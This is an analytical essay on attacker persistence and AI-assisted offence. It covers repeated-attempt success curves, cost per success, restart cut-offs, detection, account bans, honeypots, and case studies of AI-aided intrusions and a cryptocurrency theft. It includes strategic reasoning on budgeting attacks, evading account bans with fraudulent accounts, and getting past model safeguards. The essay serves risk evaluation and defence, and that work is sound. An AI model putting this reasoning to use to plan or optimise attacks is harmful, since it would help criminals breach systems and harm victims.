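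In a biology laboratory, an experiment is also a good way to check whether an attempt worked, but it is slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

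The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Participants could make as many attempts as time allowed. DNA sequencing results came back within 24 hours, and the cell task required keeping cells healthy through three successive rounds of growth. Participants who succeeded at the cell task needed a median of three attempts with language models and four without. For the DNA, virus and measurement tasks, the median was two in both groups. Only a short pipetting exercise was quick enough for more attempts, with medians of five with language models and eight without.

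If an attempt takes a week, an attacker can make eight attempts in eight weeks. If each has a 10% chance of success (p), the chance of at least one success is 57%. An attacker with a private copy of some software could make eight attempts in parallel on the same day, and hundreds more by the end of the eight weeks.

The novices also needed a checker for the models' advice. For the DNA task, the models often proposed the wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with language models requested materials sooner than the others, but didn't request the right ones any sooner. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer or to ask a useful follow-up question. An expert would have a lower f with the same model.

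The main result is only weak evidence that the models made no difference. With just nine completions in total, the data are compatible with a success rate with the models of anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the internet group's rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40% and 19%, but the tasks were much harder than they expected.

Participants with access to language models had better partial results. Among them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and their median time to success was 31 days instead of 45. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. An eight-week limit can hide such an advantage, as a token cap can.

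The gap between knowledge and practice still seems real. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions answered on a computer from about 5% to over 17%, making the odds of a correct answer about four times as high. The two studies differ in more than the setting, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Neither result should be treated as an estimate for today's models. The trial used models from mid-2025, and its participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, whereas a real attacker could do both. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

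### How learning bends the success curve

If an attacker learns from failures, the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next. Suppose it is 2% on the first attempt and increases by two percentage points after each failure, to 4%, 6%, 8% and so on. The chance that the first five attempts all fail is

$$0.98\times0.96\times0.94\times0.92\times0.90\approx0.73$$

so the chance of at least one success is 27%. With a constant 2%, it would be less than 10%.

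Failures can also teach nothing. Suppose that a new idea always has a 2% chance of working, but after the first attempt, four out of five attempts merely repeat an idea that has already failed and cannot work. Each later attempt then has a 0.4% chance. The three cases soon move far apart:

| Attempts | Learning from each failure | Constant 2% | Mostly repeating failed ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
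| 5 | 27% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 69% | 18% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% | 9.2% |

The learning curve also gets steeper until the seventh attempt and then begins to flatten, whereas with a constant chance of success, each attempt adds less to the total than the one before.

A tester who wipes the model's memory before each run would measure 2% correctly in all three cases. The forecast for ten attempts would be 18%, which is far too low for the attacker who learns and too high for the one who repeats the same ideas. More runs would measure the 2% more precisely but would not correct the forecast.

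### What an attacker gained for $36

Wei and colleagues measured what a small budget buys an attacker who improves an AI agent without outside help. They identified five ways to do this:

- make more attempts
- allow more turns in each attempt
- have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- retrain the model on its own successes
- have the model redesign the scaffold around it

The test was InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles from a competition for high school students, and the model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, released in 2024. In the baseline, a single attempt of up to 20 turns solved 58% of the 36 test puzzles on average. With eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for less than $36, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to over 81%.

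Part of the gain comes from retrying alone, because the improved score is based on several attempts and the baseline on one. If all the puzzles had been equally hard, a second attempt alone would have raised 58% to 82%. Rewriting the instructions beat plain repetition, which is better evidence of learning. After each failure, the model read the record of the failed run and its own earlier rewrites, then added new advice to the task description. This took only one extra call to the model per attempt.

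Allowing more turns also helped, but with diminishing returns. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and extra turns did not get it unstuck. This is a small-scale example of what the table's repetition column describes.

Wei and colleagues retrained the model on 33 successful runs collected from 54 practice puzzles. Five passes over these runs improved its results on the test puzzles for every number of attempts they tried. Ten passes gave a higher pass@1 on the practice puzzles, but the model's solutions became less varied and its score over many attempts fell. An attacker with only one chance might accept the loss of variety, but one who can retry would want the more varied model.

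Which of the five methods are useful depends on whether the target resets. If it does not, the attacker cannot start again with better instructions, so nearly all the improvement has to happen before the attack. Retraining the model and redesigning the scaffold can both be done in advance, but they require a set of practice tasks and many trial runs, so they take a large budget. Wei and colleagues conclude that attackers with small budgets mainly threaten targets that reset.

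The model is now very old, and the 40% figure cannot carry over to current models. A model that already solves nearly all of a benchmark in one attempt has almost no room to improve on it. Learning between attempts may well still beat repetition on harder tasks, although newer models do much of their learning within a single long run. That would help explain why some of them do better with one long run than with ten short ones.

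### What kind of feedback helps

The simplest feedback is whether an answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues told models this in only half of their runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 24% of first answers were correct in both conditions. Further submissions raised the share of questions solved to about half with feedback (a gain of 25.2 percentage points) and about a third without it (a gain of 9.3 points).

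Feedback had a much smaller effect on the other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated submissions added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, the difference in eventual success was not statistically significant. Most of this pattern is probably because models working on software or mathematics could check their work by running code. They had no such tools on Humanity's Last Exam, but they had none on HealthBench either, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

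Someone without a checker would probably gain even less from repetition than the 9.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, although neither the model nor its user would have known which. When they scored only the first or only the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

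Feedback seems to have helped partly by keeping the models looking for other answers. Without it, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. Successful runs took slightly more submissions to reach a correct answer when the models received feedback, which suggests that the models were solving questions they would otherwise have abandoned.

More detailed feedback can help a model correct a wrong answer as well as rule it out. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, July 2026) compared several ways of spending the same number of tokens on 15 hard programming tasks. Best-of-N, in which the model writes many independent programs and a perfect checker picks one that passes all the tests, levelled off at 86.7%. In the other main method, the model wrote a program, ran it, saw which test had failed and why, and revised the program. This reached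 100% in all three repetitions.

Li and Shi argue that even a perfect checker can only pick from the programs a model has written, while a failed test can lead the model to write a program it otherwise would not have. The argument is sound, but the difference of 13.3 percentage points is two tasks out of 15, and the model was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. A plateau over a limited budget also does not show that p was zero for those two tasks. Still, an attacker with a limited budget would have done better to spend it on revising programs.

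The model in the loop also got better feedback than many attackers do. The same tests guided the revisions and determined the final score, so the model saw exactly which requirement it had missed. An attacker with a private copy of the target can get similar feedback from its error logs, but a remote server may return only a refusal.

Revising in response to bad feedback can make an output worse. Li and Shi also had models design slides and figures, using either a measuring tool or an AI model that looked at a screenshot to review them. Revisions based on the tool's measurements repaired the slide layouts, while those based on the screenshot reviewer's comments made them worse. When an AI model judged 15 figures from screenshots, it rated 14 of them perfect, although measurement found only three without defects. At least 11 of the 12 faulty figures therefore passed, which puts f, the rate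 of false acceptances, above 90%. An attacker who revises using such a judge's feedback could become less likely to succeed from one attempt to the next.

### How people learn from failed attempts

People carry experience from one attempt to the next, but they do not always improve. *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines repeated failure among scientists applying for grants from the US National Institutes of Health, start-up founders, and terrorist organisations. The terrorism data cover 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations between 1970 and 2017. Yin and colleagues counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person, and compared failed attacks by the number of people wounded.

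In all three groups, the last failure before a success was on average better than the first. This suggests learning, because there would be no such improvement if success were only a matter of luck. But learning should also make long series of failures rare, and they were more common than would be expected from luck alone.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which an attempt consists of many components. For a grant application, these might be the budget, the preliminary data and the plan for managing data. For each component, a person either makes a new version, whose quality is random, or reuses the best version from the last k attempts. (Here k means the number of attempts a person draws on, not the number they make.) If the best available version has quality x, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of making a new one is

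$$(1-x)^{\alpha}$$

where a larger α means that the person is more willing to keep what they have. The better the old version, the less likely they are to replace it.

The model has a sharp threshold at k = 1/α. People below it lose good versions before they can build on them and stop improving after a few attempts, while people above it keep improving and take less time on each new attempt because they reuse more. With α = 0.6, the threshold is about 1.7, so a person who draws on only the last attempt stagnates, but drawing on the last two is enough to keep improving. Remembering more than three attempts does not further increase the long-run rate of improvement.

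The data broadly match this picture. Among people and organisations that failed repeatedly, those who eventually succeeded started no better than the rest, but their second failure was better than their first. The others showed no such improvement. Both groups failed a similar number of times, so persistence alone did not distinguish them. In the successful group, the time between attempts shrank as failures added up.

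The evidence is weakest for terrorism, the case closest to the attackers at issue here. The comparison of timing covers 446 organisations that eventually succeeded and 321 that did not, and the difference between the two groups after the second failure was not statistically significant by the usual standard. A simpler possible explanation for the long series of failures is that some organisations are less capable than others. Pooling them would produce more long series than luck would predict even if nobody learned anything, just as pooling easy and hard tasks slows the rise of pass@k. The similar starting points count against this explanation, but the number of people wounded in one failed attack is a crude measure of an organisation's ability.

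In Yin and colleagues' model, every attempt starts from nothing when k = 0, so success depends only on chance. An AI test that wipes the AI's memory before each run imposes the same condition.

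## What each further attempt costs the attacker

Every further attempt uses some of the attacker's resources, whether or not the attacker learned anything from earlier failures. On a private copy of the target, an attempt mostly uses computing time. On a live system, a failure can also alert the defenders, so the attacker may lose the only way in after an attempt that costs four dollars.

### The price of a success

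Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring an attacker's spending by the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so the expected cost is c/p. At $1 a run, an attacker would spend about $100 per success with a 1% success rate, even though that rate sounds harmless as a score.

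Irregular gives two results for a leading model:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a recently published flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The network challenge has the higher success rate but costs over four times as much per success, partly because its runs could last 1,000 iterations instead of 100. Irregular argues that testers should treat a challenge as practically solved when the success rate is low but the cost is manageable.

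An attacker who budgets only the average cost of a success may still fail. On the encryption challenge, $224 pays for about 59 runs, which give a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes about 175 runs, or $667. Half of attackers would succeed within 41 runs, for $156. When p is small, a 95% chance costs about three times the average cost of a success.

The cost per success can also be very uncertain. A rate of 4.16% matches one success in 24 runs. If the figure comes from that result, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

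When a model never solves a challenge, Irregular wants testers to state how much they spent before stopping, because $10,000 of failed runs is much stronger evidence than $2. By the rule of three, if n runs all fail, the success rate per run is probably below 3/n, so the cost per success is probably more than a third of the total spent. Failed runs totaling $10,000 therefore suggest a cost per success above roughly $3,300, an amount many criminal groups could pay. Irregular regards a record of no successes as a likely capability threshold, but that conclusion is well supported only if testers spent a large amount.

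### When to abandon a run

The cost per success depends on how many tokens each run may use. AISI expected it to be very high at small budgets, where few runs succeed, and to fall as the budget grows. It expected the cost to rise again eventually, because the extra tokens would go to runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it could not solve. AISI and Irregular both found this dip on their difficult challenges.

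Suppose tokens cost $1 per million and an attacker makes 100 runs. Five succeed after 10 million tokens, 20 after 20 million, five after 40 million and two after 80 million. The other 68 would never succeed.

| Limit per run (tokens) | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0% | $500 | no successes |
| 10 million | 5% | $1,000 | $200 |
| 20 million | 25% | $1,950 | $78 |
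| 40 million | 30% | $3,450 | $115 |
| 80 million | 32% | $6,250 | $195 |

Raising the token limit lowers the average cost per success only while each additional success costs less than the current average. Going from 20 to 40 million tokens adds $1,500 and five successes, or $300 for each, so the average rises. An attacker who wants cheap successes should therefore abandon every run at 20 million tokens and start again, but a tester who wants to know what the model can do should let runs continue to 80 million.

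The cost figures for Irregular's network challenge suggest that the limit on each run was well above the one that would have minimized the cost per success. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average and failed ones almost $42. If no successful run cost more than $10, a $10 limit would have kept every success and cut the cost per success from $965 to about $240. But an attacker would have to know in advance where to set the limit.

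Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models, for programs whose running time varies by chance. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) describes a 1993 proof by Luby and colleagues that, if the distribution of running times is known, the fastest policy on average is to restart at the same fixed cut-off every time. In the paper's own example, the best cut-off reduced the expected time to train a small neural network by 40%.

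Someone who does not know the distribution can use run lengths of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, multiplied by some basic unit. The expected time is then within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, but that factor can be substantial. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applied this schedule to a search by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best cut-off was between 12 and 24 iterations, depending on how good a solution the search had to find. With a unit of one iteration, most of the budget went to runs too short to be useful, and the search used up to 2.8 times the optimal budget.

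Restarting an unfinished attempt can also lower the success rate. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, examined 130 attempts by AI agents to repair a mathematics program, each limited to 30 calls to the model. For one model, restarting unfinished attempts after 16 calls seemed to raise the success rate by 2.3 percentage points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. For another model, restarting lowered the success rate by 42 percentage points, because many attempts succeeded late.

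Jain and Vedam also show that predicting which runs will fail is not enough, because abandoning a run is worthwhile only if a new one has a better chance of succeeding with the remaining budget. In a calculated example, a monitor that is right 90% of the time changes the success rate by anything from −5 to +35 percentage points, depending only on the new run's chance of success.

An attacker who does restart may do best to discard the old conversation. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models a retry that still has the failed attempt in its memory. Using its figures for software repairs, it calculates that three clean attempts solve 21% more tasks than three that share a memory. Wei and colleagues found that a short written lesson from each failure helped, so the harm may come from keeping the whole record.

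### What the dollar figure leaves out

Irregular notes that its metric is limited because costs differ between attackers and prices fall over time. A skilled group that has invested in tools may pay less per run than the testers did, while a novice who cannot reproduce the test setup may pay more. A challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Irregular therefore suggests repeating tests regularly or reporting token counts alongside dollars.

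The cost of an attempt depends as much on the model as on the date. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* cites AISI figures showing that one attempt of 100 million tokens on a cyber range costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek would cost less per success even if it succeeded only a fiftieth as often.

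Token prices also exclude human work. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for flaws in the institute's own cloud platform. Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most human time because it produced so many false or exaggerated reports. Only experienced engineers who knew the code could sort them. An outsider with a poor way to check the model's reports faces similar work.

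Irregular notes that tests rarely include active defences, which can make success less likely and more expensive. It also warns that cost is the wrong measure when a failed attempt closes the attack path.

### When a failure can close the way in

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after each failure the way in closes for good with probability d. To succeed on the third attempt, for instance, an attacker must fail twice and find the way still open both times. The chance of failing and being able to continue is

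$$q=(1-p)(1-d)$$

so the chance of succeeding on attempt i is pq^(i − 1). Adding these up gives the chance of success within k attempts:

$$\frac{p\,(1-q^k)}{1-q}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p) and each failed attempt has a 2% chance of closing the way in (d), a budget of 100 attempts gives the attacker about a 32% chance of success, compared with 63% if the way in never closed. Unlimited attempts raise the chance to only about 34%, because the way in usually closes before any attempt succeeds. Even with no limit, the campaign ends after about 34 attempts on average.

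| Chance of closure after each failure | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 61% | 91% |
| 2% | 8.8% | 32% | 34% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The last column is p/(p + d − pd), or roughly p/(p + d) when both are small, so it depends mainly on the ratio of p to d. If they are equal and small, the attacker eventually succeeds about half the time. An attacker with p = 1% eventually succeeds about 91% of the time if d is 0.1%. If d is 10%, that falls to about 9%, and persistence helps little.

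The same idea works for any success curve. Let S(i) be the chance of success within i attempts when nothing ever closes, with S(0) = 0. A success on attempt i counts only if the way in has survived the i − 1 earlier failures, so with closure the chance of success within k attempts is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-d)^{\,i-1}\,\bigl[S(i)-S(i-1)\bigr]$$

This discounts late successes the most. In the mixed test, where a few tasks are easy and most are very hard, a d of 2% lowers the chance of success within 100 attempts from 22% to about 14%. The relative loss is larger in the even test, where the chance falls from 63% to 32%, because a larger share of that test's successes come late.

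The formula assumes that d stays constant and that only a failed attempt can cause a closure. Both assumptions are false in some of the cases below.

### A private copy of the software

Searching copied software for flaws comes closest to d = 0. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers ran each program in a container cut off from the internet and had a copy of the model look for flaws. The model could crash the program any number of times, and a standard tool confirmed each memory error. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and uncovered a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

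The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed. The cost per success is up to $20,000 if only the most serious bug counts as a success, and perhaps $500 if any of about 40 findings does.

Even offline work has a deadline, because the software's maker may fix the flaw before the attacker can use it. Failed attempts don't bring the fix any sooner, so an attacker can beat the deadline by running many attempts in parallel. In April 2026, fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview had been fully patched, which left attackers plenty of time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

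### A monitored network

On a live network, d depends heavily on who or what is watching. AISI attacked a staging copy of a cloud platform that had the same detection systems as the real one. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take over credentials, so retrying helped expose the agent.

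Models may not retry very intelligently when blocked. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents that had already broken into a machine could secure lasting access to it. Turning on the machine's built-in protections lowered success by 13 to 30 percentage points across the agents, to between 5.5% and 13.3%, with three attempts per task. The agents often mistook a refusal for an ordinary error and repeated the blocked command with small changes. On a monitored machine, such repeats increase the risk of detection and hardly improve the odds of success.

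Closing one route may leave others open to the attacker. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues placed an AI defender on the main web server of a six-machine network, the defender secured it within five minutes. The attacker moved to a second server with the same flaw and still captured four of six targets. On the 30-machine network, the attacker captured 20 targets without a defender and between 18 and 21 with a defender on one machine.

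Defenders covering every machine reduced both totals to zero, but on the larger network they did this by making every server unreachable, and a real company could not work that way for long. A single agent with access to all the machines cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session, so token costs would not rule out this defence.

Detection can also interrupt an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. If a security team has a 5% chance of catching an intruder in any given hour, a run of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would go undetected 45% of the time. A run of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would go undetected 11% of the time, so the faster model would be about four times as likely to finish.

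If closures follow failures, an attacker does better with fewer, longer runs, even when they use more tokens per success. In the earlier example, with d = 20%, an attacker eventually succeeds 63% of the time with runs of up to 20 million tokens and 70% of the time with runs of up to 80 million. If closures instead depend on time spent inside the network, the longer runs may lose that advantage.

### A service that bans accounts

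An attacker who uses a commercial AI model can also be banned. Whether a ban ends the campaign depends on how easily the attacker can open another account. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat a ban as a delay. In their proposed evaluation, testers try to get around a model's safeguards. They keep their accounts after an offence that would have led to a ban, but the time needed to replace the account counts against them. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

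The same approach works for money. If a fraction b of failed attempts leads to a ban, and a new account costs r, the expected cost per success becomes

$$\frac{c+(1-p)\,b\,r}{p}$$

If each failed attempt at Irregular's encryption challenge carried a 10% chance of a ban and each new account cost $50, the expected cost of a success would rise from $224 to about $513. The attacker could still keep trying until the money ran out. But if the first ban were final, the same 10% risk would limit the chance of ever succeeding to about 15%.

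Well-funded users can replace banned accounts by the thousands. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Proxy services replaced accounts as they were banned, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. Many of the companies' prompts also looked harmless individually. A lone criminal asking for help with a break-in would probably find it harder to keep getting accounts and to disguise the requests.

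Some services restrict suspicious users by degrees. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This lowers p on later attempts without blocking them completely. Clymer and colleagues imagine a service that updates its defences every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks. An update would block a jailbreak for every user, so an attacker could not get around it by opening a new account. Neither measure affects an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private hardware.

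### Many cheap targets

Closure lowers the chance of breaking into a particular target, but it does not raise the expected computing cost per success for an attacker who will accept any target. With closure, an attacker makes an average of 1/(1 − q) attempts per target and succeeds on a share p/(1 − q) of targets. That works out to 1/p attempts per success, the same as without closure. The encryption challenge would still cost $224 per success at any d if new targets were free and equally vulnerable.

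Finding new targets usually costs something. At a p of 1.7% and a d of 2%, the attacker needs about 2.2 targets per success. If each costs $10 to find and study, the total rises only from $224 to $246. If every failure closes the target, the attacker needs 59 targets and the total is $812. An attacker who makes cheap attempts on many targets can therefore largely avoid the limit, as long as suitable targets are plentiful and cheap to find.

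Irregular's *Offense at Scale* predicts that this will expose organisations that were previously too small to interest skilled attackers. A software company with 50 employees may have been safe mainly because the few people able to break in had better uses for their time. Irregular also expects a growing number of attacks to overwhelm the staff who review alerts. If so, d would fall as attempts increase, and each attacker would benefit from the alerts that the others trigger.

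Switching targets doesn't help the attacker if one defensive change protects many targets at once. A software update can fix the same flaw at thousands of companies, and a victim can share the attacker's addresses and methods with others. Suppose each failed attempt, as well as affecting that target, has a 0.1% chance of exposing the method everywhere. If each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success, the attacker could expect about 17 successes before that happened, which is a good return for a criminal.

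Decoys also increase the resources an attacker needs for each real success. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, studied an AI attacker facing 20 apparently vulnerable machines, eight of which were honeypots, fake systems set up to attract and observe intruders. An attacker who divided its budget equally among all 20 would waste 40% of it and so use two thirds more for each real success. Xie and colleagues designed a policy under which the agent screens machines before entry and leaves any that look fake afterwards, so a capable agent could avoid part of that loss.

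### One target and few tries

An attacker who needs one particular target cannot switch to another when an attempt fails. Irregular gives the example of a state-backed group attacking a specific live system, where a failure could cause a political crisis, alert the defenders or permanently close the attack path. Such a group needs a high chance of success within very few attempts, and its token bill hardly matters.

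The closure model shows how high p has to be. For an eventual chance of success s, the attacker needs

$$p=\frac{s\,d}{1-s+s\,d}$$

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the chance that a failed attempt is detected and closes the way in. To have a 90% chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying until the way in closes needs a p of about 15% if d is 2%, 47% if d is 10%, and 82% if d is 50%. A group that also wants to avoid being caught must stop sooner. If d is 2%, five failures carry a nearly 10% risk of being caught, and the group needs a p of about 40% to have a 90% chance of success within five attempts.

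Such an attacker may do better with a model that costs more per success. Suppose a strong model costs $85 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a weak one costs $1.19 and succeeds 1% of the time. The weak model is cheaper per success, at $119 against $170. But if each failure has a 20% chance of shutting the attacker out for good, the attacker eventually gets in 83% of the time with the strong model and only 5% of the time with the weak one.

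Rehearsing on a private copy can raise p before the live attempt, but staying unnoticed is harder to rehearse, because the attacker may not know what the defenders can see. Recent progress on evasion has also been slow. In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra averaged a 100% success rate on both the network attack and exploitation challenges, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model.

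## How long real attackers keep trying

Costs and closure limit how long an attacker can continue, but many attackers stop before reaching those limits. The little evidence on when they stop comes from a few well-documented campaigns, decoy machines, antivirus records and 1990s experiments with students. Hardly anyone has counted how many attempts one attacker made on one target before giving up, which is the number needed to choose the right point on a success curve.

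### Many targets or many attempts

An attacker can be very active without being persistent. Suppose two attackers each make about 10,000 attempts on targets that vary like the tasks in the mixed test, where p follows Beta(0.1, 9.9). A broad attacker makes up to ten attempts on each of 1,000 targets and breaks into about 70 of them. A focused attacker makes all its attempts on one target and has a 50% chance of breaking in.

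An organisation on the broad attacker's list faces ten attempts, so its risk is 7% regardless of the campaign's size. News reports usually give the number of victims or the length of a campaign, and neither shows how many attempts each target faced.

### Why giving up can be rational

On targets that vary like the tasks in the mixed test, ten failures lower the expected p from 1% to 0.5%, so a fresh target is the better bet for an attacker who will accept any victim. More generally, if p varies between targets as Beta(a, b), the expected p of a target that has withstood n attempts is

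$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

The estimate falls faster when targets differ more. Beta(1, 99) also averages 1% but has less spread, and ten failures lower the expected p only to 0.91%. If all targets were equally hard, an attacker would have no reason to leave after failing. An attacker who learns enough from each failure may have a reason to stay.

Finding a fresh target usually costs something too. Let r be the cost of finding one, c the cost of an attempt, and m the most attempts the attacker will make on any target. If S(i) is the chance of success within i attempts, the expected cost per success is

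$$\frac{r+c\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\bigl(1-S(i)\bigr)}{S(m)}$$

The sum is the average number of attempts per target, since the attacker makes each further attempt only if all the earlier ones failed. With the Beta(0.1, 9.9) targets and attempts that cost $1, the cheapest policies are as follows:

| Cost of finding a target | Attempts before moving on | Chance of success per target | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
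| $0 | 1 | 1% | $100 |
| $1 | 5 | 4.2% | $142 |
| $10 | 17 | 9.8% | $267 |
| $100 | 74 | 20% | $839 |
| $1,000 | 405 | 31% | about $4,150 |

Of two attackers with the same model and the same kind of target, one could therefore sensibly stop after one attempt and the other after 400. The table leaves out closure and assumes that attackers know how p is distributed, though they can only guess. Its exact numbers matter less than the pattern that persistence grows as the next victim becomes harder to reach.

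An attacker who needs one particular target has reason to keep trying as long as the expected p times the value of the prize exceeds the cost of another attempt. At $1 per attempt, a $10,000 prize would justify up to 990 attempts on one of these targets, and a $1 million prize would justify nearly 100,000.

Cheaper attempts do not always make attackers more persistent. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $1 to 10 cents and a new target still costs $10 to find, the best point to give up on a target rises from 17 attempts to 74. If AI also cuts the cost of finding a target to $1, that point stays at 17, and the attacker gets through more targets.

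### A campaign that moved on

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign of this broad kind. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money, broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are firewalls, which control traffic in and out of a network. The attacker scanned the internet for devices whose management pages anyone could reach, then tried common passwords. The attacker broke into about 15 devices a day this way, without exploiting any flaw in the product.

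The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help plan the attacks, write the tools and choose next steps inside victims' networks. In several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of login credentials. But the attacker left well-defended networks for less protected ones, and AWS concludes that AI made the attacker faster and able to reach more targets, but not much more skilled.

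The case is valuable because it includes failures. The attacker left working files on a publicly accessible server, including notes on attempts that failed because the victim had patched the software or closed the necessary port, or because the flaw did not affect that version of the operating system. The final notes on one victim described its main systems as "well-protected". The AI-written plans included expected success rates and time estimates, so the attacker had at least rough figures for deciding whether to continue.

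Moving on was consistent with the calculation above, since the attacker could find new targets by scanning with almost no effort. But the attacker may have had no choice, because according to AWS, this person or group could not adapt an exploit or work out why one had failed. With a more capable model, the same attacker might have stayed longer on each network, so attackers with today's models may not behave as this one did in early 2026.

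AWS does not report how many devices the attacker tried or how many times they tried each one, so the campaign cannot provide a number for the success curve. It does support the general claim that some AI-assisted attackers give up quickly on hard targets.

### A theft that took months

The thieves who took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 kept trying after a failure. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) traces the breach to June, when an engineer responsible for the company's wallet systems installed a tampered copy of a common software tool. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and the names of teammates.

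In September, someone posing as a project director approached a different engineer about a job. After interviews that included a meeting with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded an assignment containing malicious code, which Binance's protection software did not detect. On 20 October, the attackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the computers of two more engineers, including the engineer from June. Nine days later, they began moving the money.

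*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-backed group, and that North Korea denies any role. Binance also said publicly that it had stopped 57 separate attempts by North Korean hackers during 2026, including other fake job offers, infected browser extensions and malicious video-conferencing tools.

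Any success rate calculated from these numbers is uncertain. The 57 failed attempts may have come from several groups, and they were probably not equally promising, since what the attackers learned in June may have shown them whose computer to aim for. Binance also had to identify the attackers itself, and could count only the attempts it noticed. If one group had made all 57 failed attempts, and the September approach was its only success, the rate would be 1 in 58, or 1.7%. A test with ten runs at that rate would record no successes 84% of the time.

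Detection in June closed one way into the company, but the campaign continued. Having a laptop replaced was a small setback for the attackers with billions of dollars at stake. A model that treated every detection as the loss of the target would have greatly understated the risk here.

Even this campaign may have started broadly. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a person familiar with the incident said the tampered tool had appeared in a search advertisement, which many people could have clicked on. If it did start broadly, the attackers may have become persistent only after discovering that one of their victims worked on Binance's wallets.

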